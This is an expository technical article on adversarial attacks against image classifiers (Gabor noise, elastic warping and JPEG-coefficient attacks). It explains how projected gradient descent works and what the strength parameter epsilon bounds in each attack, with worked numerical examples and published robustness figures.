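# Gabor, elastic and JPEG attacks on image classifiers: how each is defined and what epsilon measures

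## What an attack on an image classifier is, and what epsilon usually means

Gabor, elastic and JPEG attacks alter a photograph so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, puts it in the wrong one. The Gabor attack adds a striped noise texture to the picture, the elastic attack shifts its pixels, and the JPEG attack changes the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store it. To test a classifier, researchers run an attack, count how many images the classifier still gets right, and report the result with a strength setting called epsilon (ε). The name comes from an older and simpler attack, in which ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel value. In the Gabor, elastic and JPEG attacks, ε measures something else, which is different for each attack.

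### Adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In most of the experiments behind these attacks, the image is 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. The classifier turns them into a probability for each class. The loss for a given class is a number that gets larger as the probability of that class gets smaller.

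An adversarial example is an altered image that a person would still label correctly but the classifier mislabels. *Parseval Networks* (2017) defines it formally as the image with the highest loss among all images within distance ε of the original. The 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (first posted in 2019), uses a perturbation set, which contains all the altered images that an attack may produce from one original at a given ε. If the classifier labels the original correctly, any image in the set that it mislabels is an adversarial example. This definition suits the three attacks better because it does not require measuring a distance between two images.

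An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true class and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack picks a wrong class in advance and lowers the loss on that class. At the same ε, an untargeted attack will usually do more damage because it can move the image toward whichever wrong class is nearest. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used targeted attacks, with the target drawn at random from the 99 wrong classes in a 100-class dataset. The 2023 version writes its objective with the true class. Its formula minimizes the loss on that class, which would help the classifier, so the sign is presumably a mistake.

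### The L-infinity attack, one pixel at a time

The standard attack adds a list of changes δ to the original image x:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The attack is named after the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value in a list of numbers. In one example, ε = 8 and a single pixel has red 120, green 5 and blue 250.

| Channel | Original value | Permitted range at ε = 8 | Same range on the 0 to 1 scale |
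|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 120 | 112 to 128 | 0.439 to 0.502 |
| Green | 5 | 0 to 13 | 0 to 0.051 |
| Blue | 250 | 242 to 255 | 0.949 to 1 |

Green cannot fall to −3 and blue cannot rise to 258, since no such pixel values exist. The last column divides everything by 255, as much software does before passing an image to a classifier. Epsilon is divided by 255 too, so ε = 8 on the first scale is the same attack as ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. The code for *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, lists L-infinity strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32; the 2023 version lists 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People can still recognize what a picture shows at 32, the top of the older range. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), gives the example of a black swan altered by at most 32 in each value.

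A change of 8 to a single pixel value is negligible. The attack is effective because it changes all 150,528 values by that much at once and can choose separately whether to raise or lower each one.

Two other norms measure the same list of changes. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary geometric length, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. If every entry changes by exactly 8, the L-infinity norm is 8, the L2 norm is about 3,104 and the L1 norm is 1,204,224. If one red value changes by 150 and nothing else changes, all three norms equal 150. An L2 attack at ε = 150, the weakest L2 setting that the released code lists for images of 224 by 224 pixels, can therefore change a single value by 150, whereas an L-infinity attack at ε = 32 can't change any value by more than 32. The same L2 attack can instead change every value by about 0.4.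 An ε therefore needs its norm stated beside it, even when the attack only adds numbers to pixels.

### How the attacker finds the change

The attacker needs the gradient: for each entry of the image, how fast the loss would rise if that entry grew. Computing it requires access to the classifier's internals, which evaluators normally grant. Call the gradient g. For small changes,

$$\text{loss}(x+\delta) \approx \text{loss}(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

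Each term of the sum is largest when δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). This gives the fast gradient sign method, x′ = x + ε·sign(g), which takes a single step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that the method was designed to be fast rather than to produce the best possible attack. The approximation holds only near x because the gradient changes as the image changes. Kurakin and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and clipped the image back into the permitted range after each one.

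Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method behind all the attacks discussed here, follows the same pattern:

1. Choose a starting δ at random within the permitted range.
2. Run the classifier on x + δ and compute the loss and its gradient.
3. Move δ a small step in the direction that helps the attack.
4. Project, meaning return δ to the permitted range if the step has left it. Under an L-infinity bound, cut any entry above ε back to ε and raise any entry below −ε to −ε. Keep the pixel values between 0 and 255 as well.
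5. Go back to the second step, for a set number of rounds.

Suppose ε is 8, the step is 3, and the red value of 120 starts with δ = +4. One step takes δ to +7 and the next to +10, which the projection cuts to +8, making the red value 128. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers δ to +5. Under an L2 bound, if the length of the whole list δ exceeds ε, the attacker multiplies every entry by the same factor to bring the length down to ε. Projection is awkward under an L1 bound, where Kang and colleagues instead used the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which doesn't need it.

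### Training against an attack, and scoring the result

In adversarial training, the best-known defence, the developer attacks each batch of training images using the current model, then updates the model on the attacked images with their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) describes this as two nested problems, in which the attacker looks for the change that maximises the loss and the developer looks for the model parameters that minimise that maximum. The paper cites a theorem that the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for improving the model. The theorem assumes smooth functions and an exact worst case. PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

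Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Kaufmann and colleagues report results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, on the ImageNet photograph collection. With ordinary training, it classifies 76.1% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under an L-infinity attack at 4/255. Adversarial training at 8/255 raises accuracy under the same attack to 38.9% but lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 54.5%.

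Measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an image counts as a success for the model if this particular run of PGD failed to fool it, even though a better search might have succeeded. Kaufmann and colleagues found that DINOv2, a large pretrained network, kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 but dropped to 0.0% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. With the same change of attack, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only fell from 38.9% to 33.8%.

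### From pixel changes to latent variables

PGD does not care whether the numbers it adjusts are pixel changes. Any numbers will do, so long as the attacker can compute how the loss responds to them. Kaufmann and colleagues use this to write every attack in the 2023 version in one form:

$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here δ is the attack's latent variables, the numbers that PGD optimises, and A is a differentiable function that computes the altered image x′ from x and δ. The bound on δ uses either the L-infinity or the L2 norm. In the standard attack, A is addition, A(x, δ) = x + δ, and the norm is L-infinity. The change to the image, x′ − x, is then δ itself, so the bound on δ also limits how much each pixel can change.

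With another A, ε still bounds δ precisely, but turning that into a bound on pixel change requires knowing both the picture and A. For example, a toy attack with one latent variable δ could brighten the picture by computing x′ = (1 + δ)·x. At ε = 0.1, a pixel value of 200 can change by up to 20, while a value of 10 can change by up to 1.

Epsilon can also sit somewhere else altogether. Suppose the attack renders a pattern R(δ) from its latent variables and adds it to the image:

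$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, R(\delta)$$

The range of δ is now fixed, and ε multiplies the finished pattern. For the L-infinity attack, this is equivalent to using ε to bound δ, since a change of at most 8 is 8 times a number of at most 1. For a rendered pattern, the two definitions can differ considerably. Raising ε makes new patterns available if ε bounds the latent variables, but if ε is a multiplier, the attacker chooses from the same patterns and only applies them more strongly.

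The JPEG and elastic attacks use ε in the first way, as a bound on latent variables. For Gabor, Kang, Sun and colleagues note in the middle version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that the latent space is independent of ε, which suggests the second way. But the 2023 parameter list gives Gabor an L-infinity bound, so the meaning of ε for Gabor depends on the version.

### Where the three attacks come from

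Kang and colleagues published the elastic and JPEG attacks together in May 2019, in the paper on transfer between perturbation types. They adapted the elastic attack from earlier work by Xiao and co-authors and believed the JPEG attack was new. The Gabor attack followed in August 2019, in the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu had already found, in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (2019), that classifiers are sensitive to Gabor noise, a texture that resembles the filters these networks learn from natural photographs.

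The August paper later changed so much that its title now refers to more than one set of results. The middle version cites conference papers from 2020, and the 2023 version has a new first author and many more attacks.

| Text | Attacks | Summary score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 paper | Five types, including elastic and JPEG | None |
| 2019 version | Ten, now with Gabor, fog and snow, and JPEG under three norms | UAR, accuracy relative to models trained on the same attack |
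| Middle version | Eight, six of them in the benchmark | mUAR, the mean of six UAR scores |
| 2023 version | Nineteen, eight of them in the core benchmark | UA2, mean accuracy over the eight |

Most researchers working on defences trained a model against L-infinity attacks and then tested it against L-infinity attacks. Such a test doesn't show how well the model resists other kinds of attack, which real attackers may use. For example, online advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Kang and colleagues, who give this example, wanted attacks unlike the usual ones, to keep out of training and use only for testing.

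In the 2023 figures, the ResNet-50 that kept 38.9% accuracy against L-infinity kept 6.9% against JPEG, 11.8% against elastic and 1.2% against Gabor, all at the benchmark's medium strength. That drop proves little on its own, because someone chose what "medium" means for each attack, and a smaller ε would have given higher accuracy. Comparing two models on the same attack at the same ε avoids this problem. A second ResNet-50, trained against L2 attacks, did slightly worse than the first against L-infinity (34.1%) but far better against JPEG (39.7%). Someone choosing between the two on L-infinity accuracy alone would therefore pick the model that is much weaker against JPEG.

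### Attacks and ordinary corruptions

Some of these attacks share their names with ordinary kinds of image damage. Saving a photograph at low JPEG quality discards detail by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the classifier. The test set ImageNet-C measures how well classifiers handle this kind of damage, including noise, blur and weather. The JPEG attack also changes the coefficients used in JPEG compression, but at every step it uses the classifier's gradient to choose which ones to change and in which direction. A model's score on compressed photographs therefore measures average-case robustness, while its score under the JPEG attack is an attempt to measure the worst case.

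Kaufmann and colleagues measured the effect of optimisation by running their attacks with the latent variables left at their random starting values. On 1,000 test images, an ordinary ResNet-50 with 75.2% clean accuracy scored 74.3% under unoptimised JPEG changes, 62.8% under elastic and 47.7% under Gabor. With optimisation, the figures were 0%, 22.2% and 30.4%. The main results in the same version of the paper are lower for elastic and Gabor, at 4.4% and 0.9%, so the size of the gap varies between runs. The gap is largest for JPEG, where random changes within the permitted range lowered accuracy by only about one point. Gabor noise lowered it by 27.5 points even without optimisation.

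Tests with and without optimisation can rank models in opposite orders. The ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% over the eight core attacks without optimisation, and the L2-trained one averaged 43.2%. With optimisation, they averaged 1.6% and 13.9%.

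## The JPEG attack: changing compression coefficients

JPEG compression stores a picture as numbers that give the amounts of fixed wave patterns, instead of as pixel values. The JPEG attack changes these numbers and then decodes the result into an ordinary picture for the classifier. Its ε limits how much the stored numbers can change. Depending on the pattern, the same change in a stored number can move a pixel by 2 grey levels or by 24 (a grey level is one unit on the 0 to 255 scale).

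### From pixels to coefficients

The JPEG attack draws on *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017), which expresses JPEG as a series of operations that a neural-network library can differentiate. This version omits the final step of real JPEG, which packs the numbers into a smaller file without changing them.

The chain starts with colour. JPEG turns each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr:

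$$
\begin{aligned}
Y &= 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B\\
C_b &= 128 - 0.169R - 0.331G + 0.5B\\
C_r &= 128 + 0.5R - 0.419G - 0.081B
\end{aligned}
$$

The pixel from the earlier example, with red 120, green 5 and blue 250, has a Y of about 67, a Cb of about 231 and a Cr of about 166. People see finer detail in brightness than in colour, so JPEG keeps Y at full size and replaces each 2 by 2 square of Cb or Cr values with its average. A 224 by 224 image then has 50,176 brightness values and 12,544 values in each of the two colour channels, for a total of 75,264, half as many as in the original image.

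JPEG next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to every block separately. For a block with values B(x, y), where x and y run from 0 to 7, the transform computes 64 coefficients:

$$C(u,v)=\frac{\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)}{4}\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}B(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here α(0) = 1/√2 and α(u) = 1 for every other u. Each coefficient is the weight of one cosine pattern in the block. C(0,0) is the weight of the flat pattern and equals eight times the block's average. The patterns get finer as u and v grow, and the pattern for C(7,7) is close to a chessboard.

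Up to this point only the averaging of colour has lost information. The heavy loss comes with quantisation, which divides each coefficient by an entry in a fixed table Q and rounds to the nearest whole number:

$$D(u,v)=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{C(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

If x counts pixels from left to right and y from top to bottom, the standard table for brightness, with u numbering its rows and v its columns, is

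$$
Q=\begin{bmatrix}
16&12&14&14&18&24&49&72\\
11&12&13&17&22&35&64&92\\
10&14&16&22&37&55&78&95\\
16&19&24&29&56&64&87&98\\
24&26&40&51&68&81&103&112\\
40&58&57&87&109&104&121&100\\
51&60&69&80&103&113&120&103\\
61&55&56&62&77&92&101&99
\end{bmatrix}
$$

The entries grow toward the bottom right because fine patterns contribute less to what people see, as Georgia Tech's *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* explains. The table for the colour channels is coarser, and 51 of its 64 entries are 99. Shin and Song's appendix, which gives the formulas, has two misprints. It gives α as 0 where it should be 1, which would set 63 of the 64 coefficients to zero, and it has a 10 in the brightness table in place of 101.

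A quality setting q between 0 and 100 scales both tables. The scaling factor is 50/q when q is below 50 and 2 − 2q/100 when q is 50 or higher. Quality 50 therefore leaves the tables unchanged, quality 25 doubles every entry, and quality 75 halves every entry.

Suppose a block has an average brightness of 100.7 and a C(7,7) of 40. The first coefficient is 805.6, which becomes 50.35 after division by 16 and then rounds to 50. C(7,7) becomes 40/99, or about 0.4, and rounds to 0. Decoding reverses these steps, first multiplying by the table entries to get 800 and 0. The inverse transform then produces a block with an average of exactly 100 and none of the finest pattern. Finally, the decoder restores the colour channels to full size and converts everything to red, green and blue.

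### Getting a gradient through rounding

Rounding is an obstacle for PGD because its output stays flat almost everywhere. Moving 50.35 to 50.36 still gives 50, so the gradient is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Shin and Song replace rounding with

$$\operatorname{round}_{\text{approx}}(x)=\operatorname{round}(x)+\bigl(x-\operatorname{round}(x)\bigr)^3$$

This formula differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, and its slope is 3(x − round(x))². At 50.35 it gives 50.043 with a slope of 0.37, while at 50.05 the slope is under 0.01. The gradient is therefore largest for values near a rounding boundary, which are also the values that a small change can push across it.

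Shin and Song attacked a defence that compresses every image before classifying it. They put the differentiable JPEG in front of a pretrained ResNet-50, attacked the combination, and tested the resulting images against TensorFlow's ordinary JPEG encoder. The approximation was close enough for the attack to work against the real encoder. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and a ten-step attack that changed no value by more than 1/255. With the defence compressing at quality 25, the model's accuracy was 52.0% when the attack ignored compression and 12.9% when it took gradients through the approximation at the same quality.

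The attack's success depended on knowing the JPEG quality setting. Without compression, the model's accuracy was 62.2% on images made for quality 25, compared with 70.7% on unaltered images. In a targeted attack with changes of up to 9/255, images made for quality 75 succeeded 94.6% of the time at that setting but 6.0% of the time at quality 50. Combining gradients from models at three quality settings and a model without compression, with more weight on those the image had not yet fooled, mostly removed this dependence. With changes of up to 7/255, the combination raised the targeted success rate against quality 25 from 0.1% to 69.1%.

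Other methods handle the rounding differently. A later differentiable JPEG, listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms, is on average 3.47 decibels closer to the reference encoder than the best earlier approximation, which corresponds to less than half the mean squared error. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) uses a soft quantiser so that training can adjust the compression along with the network. *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses gradients with respect to the DCT coefficients to guide the rounding of each one, which produces a compressed adversarial image directly.

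### The constraint and its three norms

In Shin and Song's experiments ε still bounds the change in pixel values, and compression is an obstacle that the image has to survive. Kang and colleagues moved the bound itself into the encoded space. They write JPEG(x) for the linear part of the encoder, before any rounding, and require

$$\|\mathrm{JPEG}(x)-\mathrm{JPEG}(x')\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

That was the only form in May 2019. The 2019 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* kept the construction and added two more norms. If d is the list of differences between the encoded numbers of x′ and those of x, the three attacks require

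$$
\max_k |d_k|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k d_k^2}\le\varepsilon,\qquad \textstyle\sum_k |d_k|\le\varepsilon
$$

for L-infinity, L2 and L1 respectively. In the code that Kang, Sun and colleagues released with the 2019 version, the three attacks have the names jpeg_linf, jpeg_l2 and jpeg_l1, and the strongest listed settings for 224 by 224 images are 2, 256 and 131,072. These numbers are less far apart than they look. If the encoder produces 75,264 numbers, as Shin and Song's does, and the attacker changes all of them equally, the three budgets allow changes of 2, 0.93 and 1.74 per number. The attacks differ much more when the attacker concentrates the change in a few places. Under L-infinity, a single coefficient can never move by more than 2. Under L2, the attacker may spend the whole budget on one coefficient and move it by 256, which would drive many of the block's pixels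 to black or white.

Kang and colleagues run PGD directly on the encoded numbers, z = JPEG(x′). Under the L-infinity bound, projection then works as it does on pixels. To turn z back into a picture, they apply a right inverse of JPEG, a decoder R for which JPEG(R(z)) = z. Encoding a picture and then decoding it with R may not return the original picture.

JPEG encoding can lose colour detail by averaging neighbouring values. Four neighbouring Cb values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 become a single 25, which the decoder can only turn into something like four values of 25. Averaging those gives 25 again, as the definition requires, but the original values are lost. If the attack's encoder averages colour in this way, then even at ε = 0 the attack returns a picture with slightly blurred colour, whereas the standard L-infinity attack returns the original exactly.

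The bound also holds exactly only for z, because Kang and colleagues clip the decoded pixel values to the range 0 to 255. If clipping changes a value, encoding the image no longer gives z, and the encoded distance from the original can exceed ε.

### Linear decoding or rounding

The linear construction has no rounding step between the attacker's numbers and the pixels, so PGD doesn't need Shin and Song's approximation. In the middle version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues describe a different procedure, in which the attack perturbs the DCT coefficients under an L-infinity bound, quantises them and then transforms them back into pixels. This version uses Shin and Song's ideas to make the process differentiable.

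The difference between linear decoding and exact rounding matters most when ε is small. Suppose a coefficient is 50.35 after division by the quantization table, and the attacker raises it by 0.1. Linear decoding changes the picture by a tenth of a step. Exact rounding gives 50 both before and after, so the picture stays the same. If the coefficient starts at 50.45, the same rise takes it to 50.55, which rounds to 51 and changes the picture by a whole step. With exact rounding, a small ε would determine which coefficients the attacker can push to a different integer, but it would be a poor measure of the size of the resulting change.

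The cubic formula falls between linear decoding and exact rounding. It turns 50.35 and 50.45 into 50.04 and 50.09, shrinking the attacker's change of a tenth of a step by about half. Its output still jumps at the rounding boundary, from 50.125 to 50.875. Two implementations with the same table and the same ε could therefore produce attacks of different strength, depending on which of the three methods they use.

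### From one quantisation step to grey levels

A linear transform may or may not include the division by the table, since dividing by fixed numbers is itself linear. If it does, one unit of ε is one quantisation step, and the effect on the pixels follows from the inverse transform. Raising C(u, v) by an amount Δ changes the pixel at (x, y) by

$$\Delta\cdot\frac{\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)}{4}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

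For the block average, Δ is 16 and the factor is 1/8 everywhere, so all 64 pixels shift by 2 grey levels. For the finest pattern, Δ is 99 and the factor reaches about 0.24 near the centre of the block, so some pixels shift by about 24. The table gives the same calculation for four of the patterns, using the standard brightness table at quality 50.

| Coefficient | Table entry | Brightness change per pixel from one step |
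|---|---|---|
| C(0,0), the block average | 16 | 2.0 at every pixel |
| C(1,1), a slow wave in both directions | 12 | 0.1 to 2.9 |
| C(4,4), a medium wave | 68 | 8.5 at every pixel |
| C(7,7), the finest pattern | 99 | 0.9 to 23.8 |

Changing any coefficient other than the block average brightens some pixels and darkens others. The L-infinity form lets the attacker change all 64 coefficients at once. At ε = 1, a full step in every coefficient changes the block's pixels by a root-mean-square average of 67 grey levels, before pixel values are clipped to the range 0 to 255. At ε = 0.0625, the weakest listed setting, the change is about 4 grey levels. Most of that change is in the fine patterns, where the table entries are largest.

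### Why the table's weights matter for the L2 form

The 64 cosine patterns are at right angles to one another and each has length 1, so the DCT acts on a block like a rotation. It preserves L2 length:

$$\sum_{x,y}B(x,y)^2=\sum_{u,v}C(u,v)^2$$

In the example above, a shift of 2 at each of 64 pixels has an L2 length of 16, equal to the change in the coefficient. Changing the coefficient of the finest pattern by 99 likewise gives a pixel change with an L2 length of 99, even though no single pixel changes by more than 24.

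Without the table, an L2 bound on the coefficients would limit the length of the pixel change in nearly the same way as the ordinary L2 attack. The only difference would come from the colour step. A brightness change becomes √3 times as long because it is added to red, green and blue alike, and a change in the half-size colour channels grows more because each value covers four pixels.

Dividing by the table changes the shape of the permitted set. One unit of ε allows a brightness change of length 10 in the pattern with the smallest entry and 121 in the pattern with the largest. The same ε therefore allows up to about twelve times as much pixel change in fine patterns as in coarse ones, whereas the ordinary L2 attack allows the same amount in both. Even without the table, the L-infinity and L1 forms differ from their pixel versions, because a rotation doesn't preserve either norm.

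### What the released strengths imply about the unit

Neither the formula nor the released code's README gives a quality setting or a unit. The README does list scores for how well models withstand each attack after training against it, and these narrow down the possible settings and units.

One unit of the encoded numbers must represent a larger change than one unit of a plain DCT coefficient of pixels on the 0 to 255 scale. If the two were equal, the strongest L2-JPEG setting, 256, would keep the L2 length of the pixel change below 1,000, because converting back to red, green and blue stretches a change by a factor of at most about 3.8. Models trained against the ordinary L2 attack keep 72.6% accuracy at ε = 1,200, so their accuracy under this weaker attack should be at least as high. Kang, Sun and colleagues instead list an accuracy of 3.4% for L2-JPEG at 256.

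If epsilon measured plain coefficients of pixels on the 0 to 1 scale, the allowed changes would be too large. Even the weakest L2-JPEG setting, 8, would allow brightness changes with an L2 length of about 3,500 on the 0 to 255 scale. Models trained against ordinary L2 changes of 2,400 keep only 59.1% accuracy against them, yet the listed accuracy for L2-JPEG at 8 is 84.8%.

Quantisation steps from a table with entries in the tens fit between these two. The best match in the list also supports this reading. L2-JPEG at 64 leaves 72.3%, almost the same as ordinary L2 at 1,200, so one encoded unit does about as much damage as 19 units of pixel length. This is an inference from scores, and two attacks with equal scores need not change the pixels by equal amounts, but quantisation steps are still the most plausible reading for the 2019 code. The May 2019 range of 0.03125 to 1 overlaps with the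 code's L-infinity range of 0.0625 to 2, and the middle version also trains against JPEG at ε = 2, so all three probably use the same unit.

Readers can't infer the quality setting from the scores. As long as the attack decodes linearly, doubling every table entry and halving ε gives exactly the same attack, so quality 50 at ε = 1 is the same as quality 75 at ε = 2. The size of an ε given in quantisation steps therefore depends on the table, and the conversion to 2 and 24 grey levels holds only for quality 50. Converting a published value requires the table from the source file that defines the attack.

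### The 2023 version and its 255ths

In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues keep only the L-infinity form. In their general notation, the latent variables δ are changes to the encoded numbers, and the function A adds these changes and decodes the result. They set ε to 1/255, 3/255 or 6/255 for low, medium and high distortion, on both ImageNet and the small images of CIFAR-10.

In the JPEG attack, epsilon limits the change in encoded values, and the paper doesn't define one encoded unit. The bound therefore differs from that of the standard attack, where 3/255 would let each pixel value change by at most 3 grey levels, although both are written the same way. The table shows how far 3/255 would shift the average brightness of a block under different definitions of the unit, again with the standard quantization table at quality 50.

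| What ε = 3/255 bounds | Largest shift in the block average, in grey levels |
|---|---|
| Pixel values, as in the standard attack | 3 |
| Quantisation steps, with pixels on the 0 to 255 scale | 0.02 |
| Plain DCT coefficients, with pixels on the 0 to 1 scale | 0.4 |
| Coefficients of pixels on the 0 to 1 scale, divided by the unscaled table | 6 |

The last row, which amounts to three quantisation steps in every coefficient, is unlikely. If the random starting values were spread evenly over that range, they would obscure the picture with noise of more than 100 grey levels, yet unoptimised JPEG changes lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by only about one point. The second and third rows are both compatible with so small a drop, although they differ by a factor of 16.

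Even if the encoded values are plain coefficients, which would make 255ths a natural notation, the bound is not a limit on pixel brightness. It would let the average brightness of a block move by at most 0.4 grey levels, much less than the 3 that the pixel attack allows. But if all 64 coefficients changed by 3 and their effects added up at one pixel, its brightness would move by about 21 grey levels, seven times the pixel attack's limit.

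The 2023 values also can't be compared with the earlier ones, because the published descriptions don't establish that the two versions share a unit, table or decoding. If they shared all three, the newer attack would be very weak at 3/255, or about 0.012, which is less than a fifth of the weakest L-infinity setting in the 2019 code.

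## The elastic attack: moving pixels

The elastic attack warps a picture by changing where each pixel takes its value from. Apart from some blending between neighbouring pixels, it adds no new brightness or colour. Before the 2023 version, ε is a number of pixels, so it is easier to visualise than the JPEG attack's ε. But this ε caps the displacements before the attack smooths them, and smoothing shrinks many patterns of displacement to a small fraction of ε.

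### Reading each pixel from a displaced position

Kang and colleagues write the attack as

$$x' = \mathrm{Flow}(x, V), \qquad x'(i,j) = x\bigl((i,j) + V(i,j)\bigr)$$

The displacement field V holds two numbers for each pixel, taken here as a distance along the row and a distance down the column. Red, green and blue share the same displacement, so a 224 by 224 picture needs 100,352 numbers. Each displacement points from a pixel in the new picture to the place in the old picture where its value comes from. If V is (16, 0) everywhere, every pixel takes the value 16 pixels to its right, and the picture moves left.

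Displacements are rarely whole numbers, so the attack needs a value for positions between pixels. It uses bilinear interpolation, an average of the four surrounding pixels in which nearer pixels count for more. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, the source of the attack, give the formula

$$x'(i,j)=\sum_{q} x(q)\,\bigl(1-|u-u_q|\bigr)\bigl(1-|v-v_q|\bigr)$$

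where (u, v) is the displaced position and q runs over the four pixels around it. Suppose the pixel at (100, 50) has a displacement of (2.3, 0.4). The attack reads the old picture at (102.3, 50.4), between these four pixels:

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Value times weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (102, 50) | 200 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 84.0 |
| (103, 50) | 100 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 18.0 |
| (102, 51) | 180 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 50.4 |
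| (103, 51) | 60 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 7.2 |

The new value is the sum of the last column, 159.6. Moving the reading position another 0.1 pixels to the right gives 148.8. The value changes gradually as the position moves, so PGD has a gradient to follow. If the attack used the value of the nearest whole pixel instead, the gradient would be zero almost everywhere, as it is with rounding in JPEG.

But the gradient depends only on those four pixels. A patch ten pixels away might suit the attacker much better, but it doesn't affect the gradient until the reading position reaches it. This may be partly why Kang and colleagues found the elastic attack harder to optimise than their others. They gave it extra PGD steps and were still not confident they had solved the problem.

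### What a displacement does to pixel values

In a flat region, such as a uniformly blue sky, pixel values don't change at any ε, provided the reading position stays inside the region. Where brightness rises gently, by 3 grey levels per pixel, a displacement of 2 pixels in the direction of the rise changes the value by 6. At a sharp edge between black and white, a displacement of one pixel can change the value by the full 255.

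Even small displacements can change pixel values a lot. The weakest elastic setting in the code that Kang, Sun and colleagues released for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, is ε = 0.25. Moving a quarter of a pixel across an edge between black and white changes the value there by about 64 grey levels, twice what the strongest listed L-infinity setting allows. But the elastic attacker has little control over these changes because it can only draw on nearby pixels, whereas an L-infinity attacker can raise or lower each value freely within its limit.

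Interpolation also blurs the image. If a picture has alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, reading every pixel half a position to the right averages one black and one white value, so the stripes become a uniform grey of 127.5. The attack can therefore erase the finest detail at ε = 0.5, even though a person would see no movement in the picture. Interpolated values stay between 0 and 255 because each is an average of values already in that range.

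Xiao and colleagues chose this kind of change because distances between pixel values are a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel leaves it looking the same but produces a large L2 distance. In a 224 by 224 picture that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the boundary by one pixel changes 672 values by 255 each. That change has an L2 length of about 6,610, which is larger than the strongest L2 setting in the released code, 4,800.

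### Smoothing, and what epsilon bounds

If every pixel could choose its displacement independently, the attack could scramble the picture into noise. Kang and colleagues prevent this by computing V from a raw field W, which has the same size. Each displacement in V is a weighted average of the raw displacements around it:

$$V(i,j)=\sum_{a=-12}^{12}\;\sum_{b=-12}^{12} K(a,b)\,W(i+a,\,j+b), \qquad K(a,b)\propto e^{-(a^2+b^2)/18}$$

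K is a 25 by 25 Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Its weights fall to 61% of the central weight at a distance of 3 pixels and to 14% at 6 pixels. The figures below assume that the weights add up to 1, as is usual for a smoothing kernel, so the central weight is about 0.0177.

PGD optimises W, and the constraint applies to W:

$$\|W(i,j)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel } (i,j)$$

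Both raw numbers at each pixel must be at most ε in absolute value, so projection works as it does in the L-infinity attack. In the earlier notation, W is the latent variable δ, and the function A smooths W and then warps the picture.

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, no displacement in V can exceed ε along either axis either. How close it gets depends on how well neighbouring entries of W agree. The strongest setting for ImageNet-100, ε = 16, permits the following, away from the borders of the picture:

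| Raw field W at ε = 16 | Resulting displacement in V |
|---|---|
| 16 along the row at every pixel | 16 pixels everywhere |
| A wave of height 16, repeating every 48 pixels | up to 14.8 pixels |
| A wave of height 16, repeating every 24 pixels | up to 11.8 pixels |
| A wave of height 16, repeating every 12 pixels | up to 4.7 pixels |
| A wave of height 16, repeating every 6 pixels | about 0.1 pixels |
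| 16 or −16 at random, independently for each entry | typically 1.5 pixels along each axis |
| 16 along the row at one pixel, 0 elsewhere | 0.28 pixels at that pixel, less around it |

The single entry moves its pixel by 16 times the central weight. Entries with random signs mostly cancel, typically leaving a shift of 16 times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or 16 × 0.094 ≈ 1.5 pixels. The ceiling applies to each axis separately, so a field with 16 in both directions moves the picture by 22.6 pixels diagonally.

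A fairly small region can move by nearly the limit without a shift of the whole picture. If W is 16 throughout a block of 13 by 13 pixels and 0 outside it, the centre of the block moves by about 15 pixels. The attacker can therefore move an animal's eye or a letter on a sign almost independently of the rest of the picture, but can't move a single hair without moving its surroundings too.

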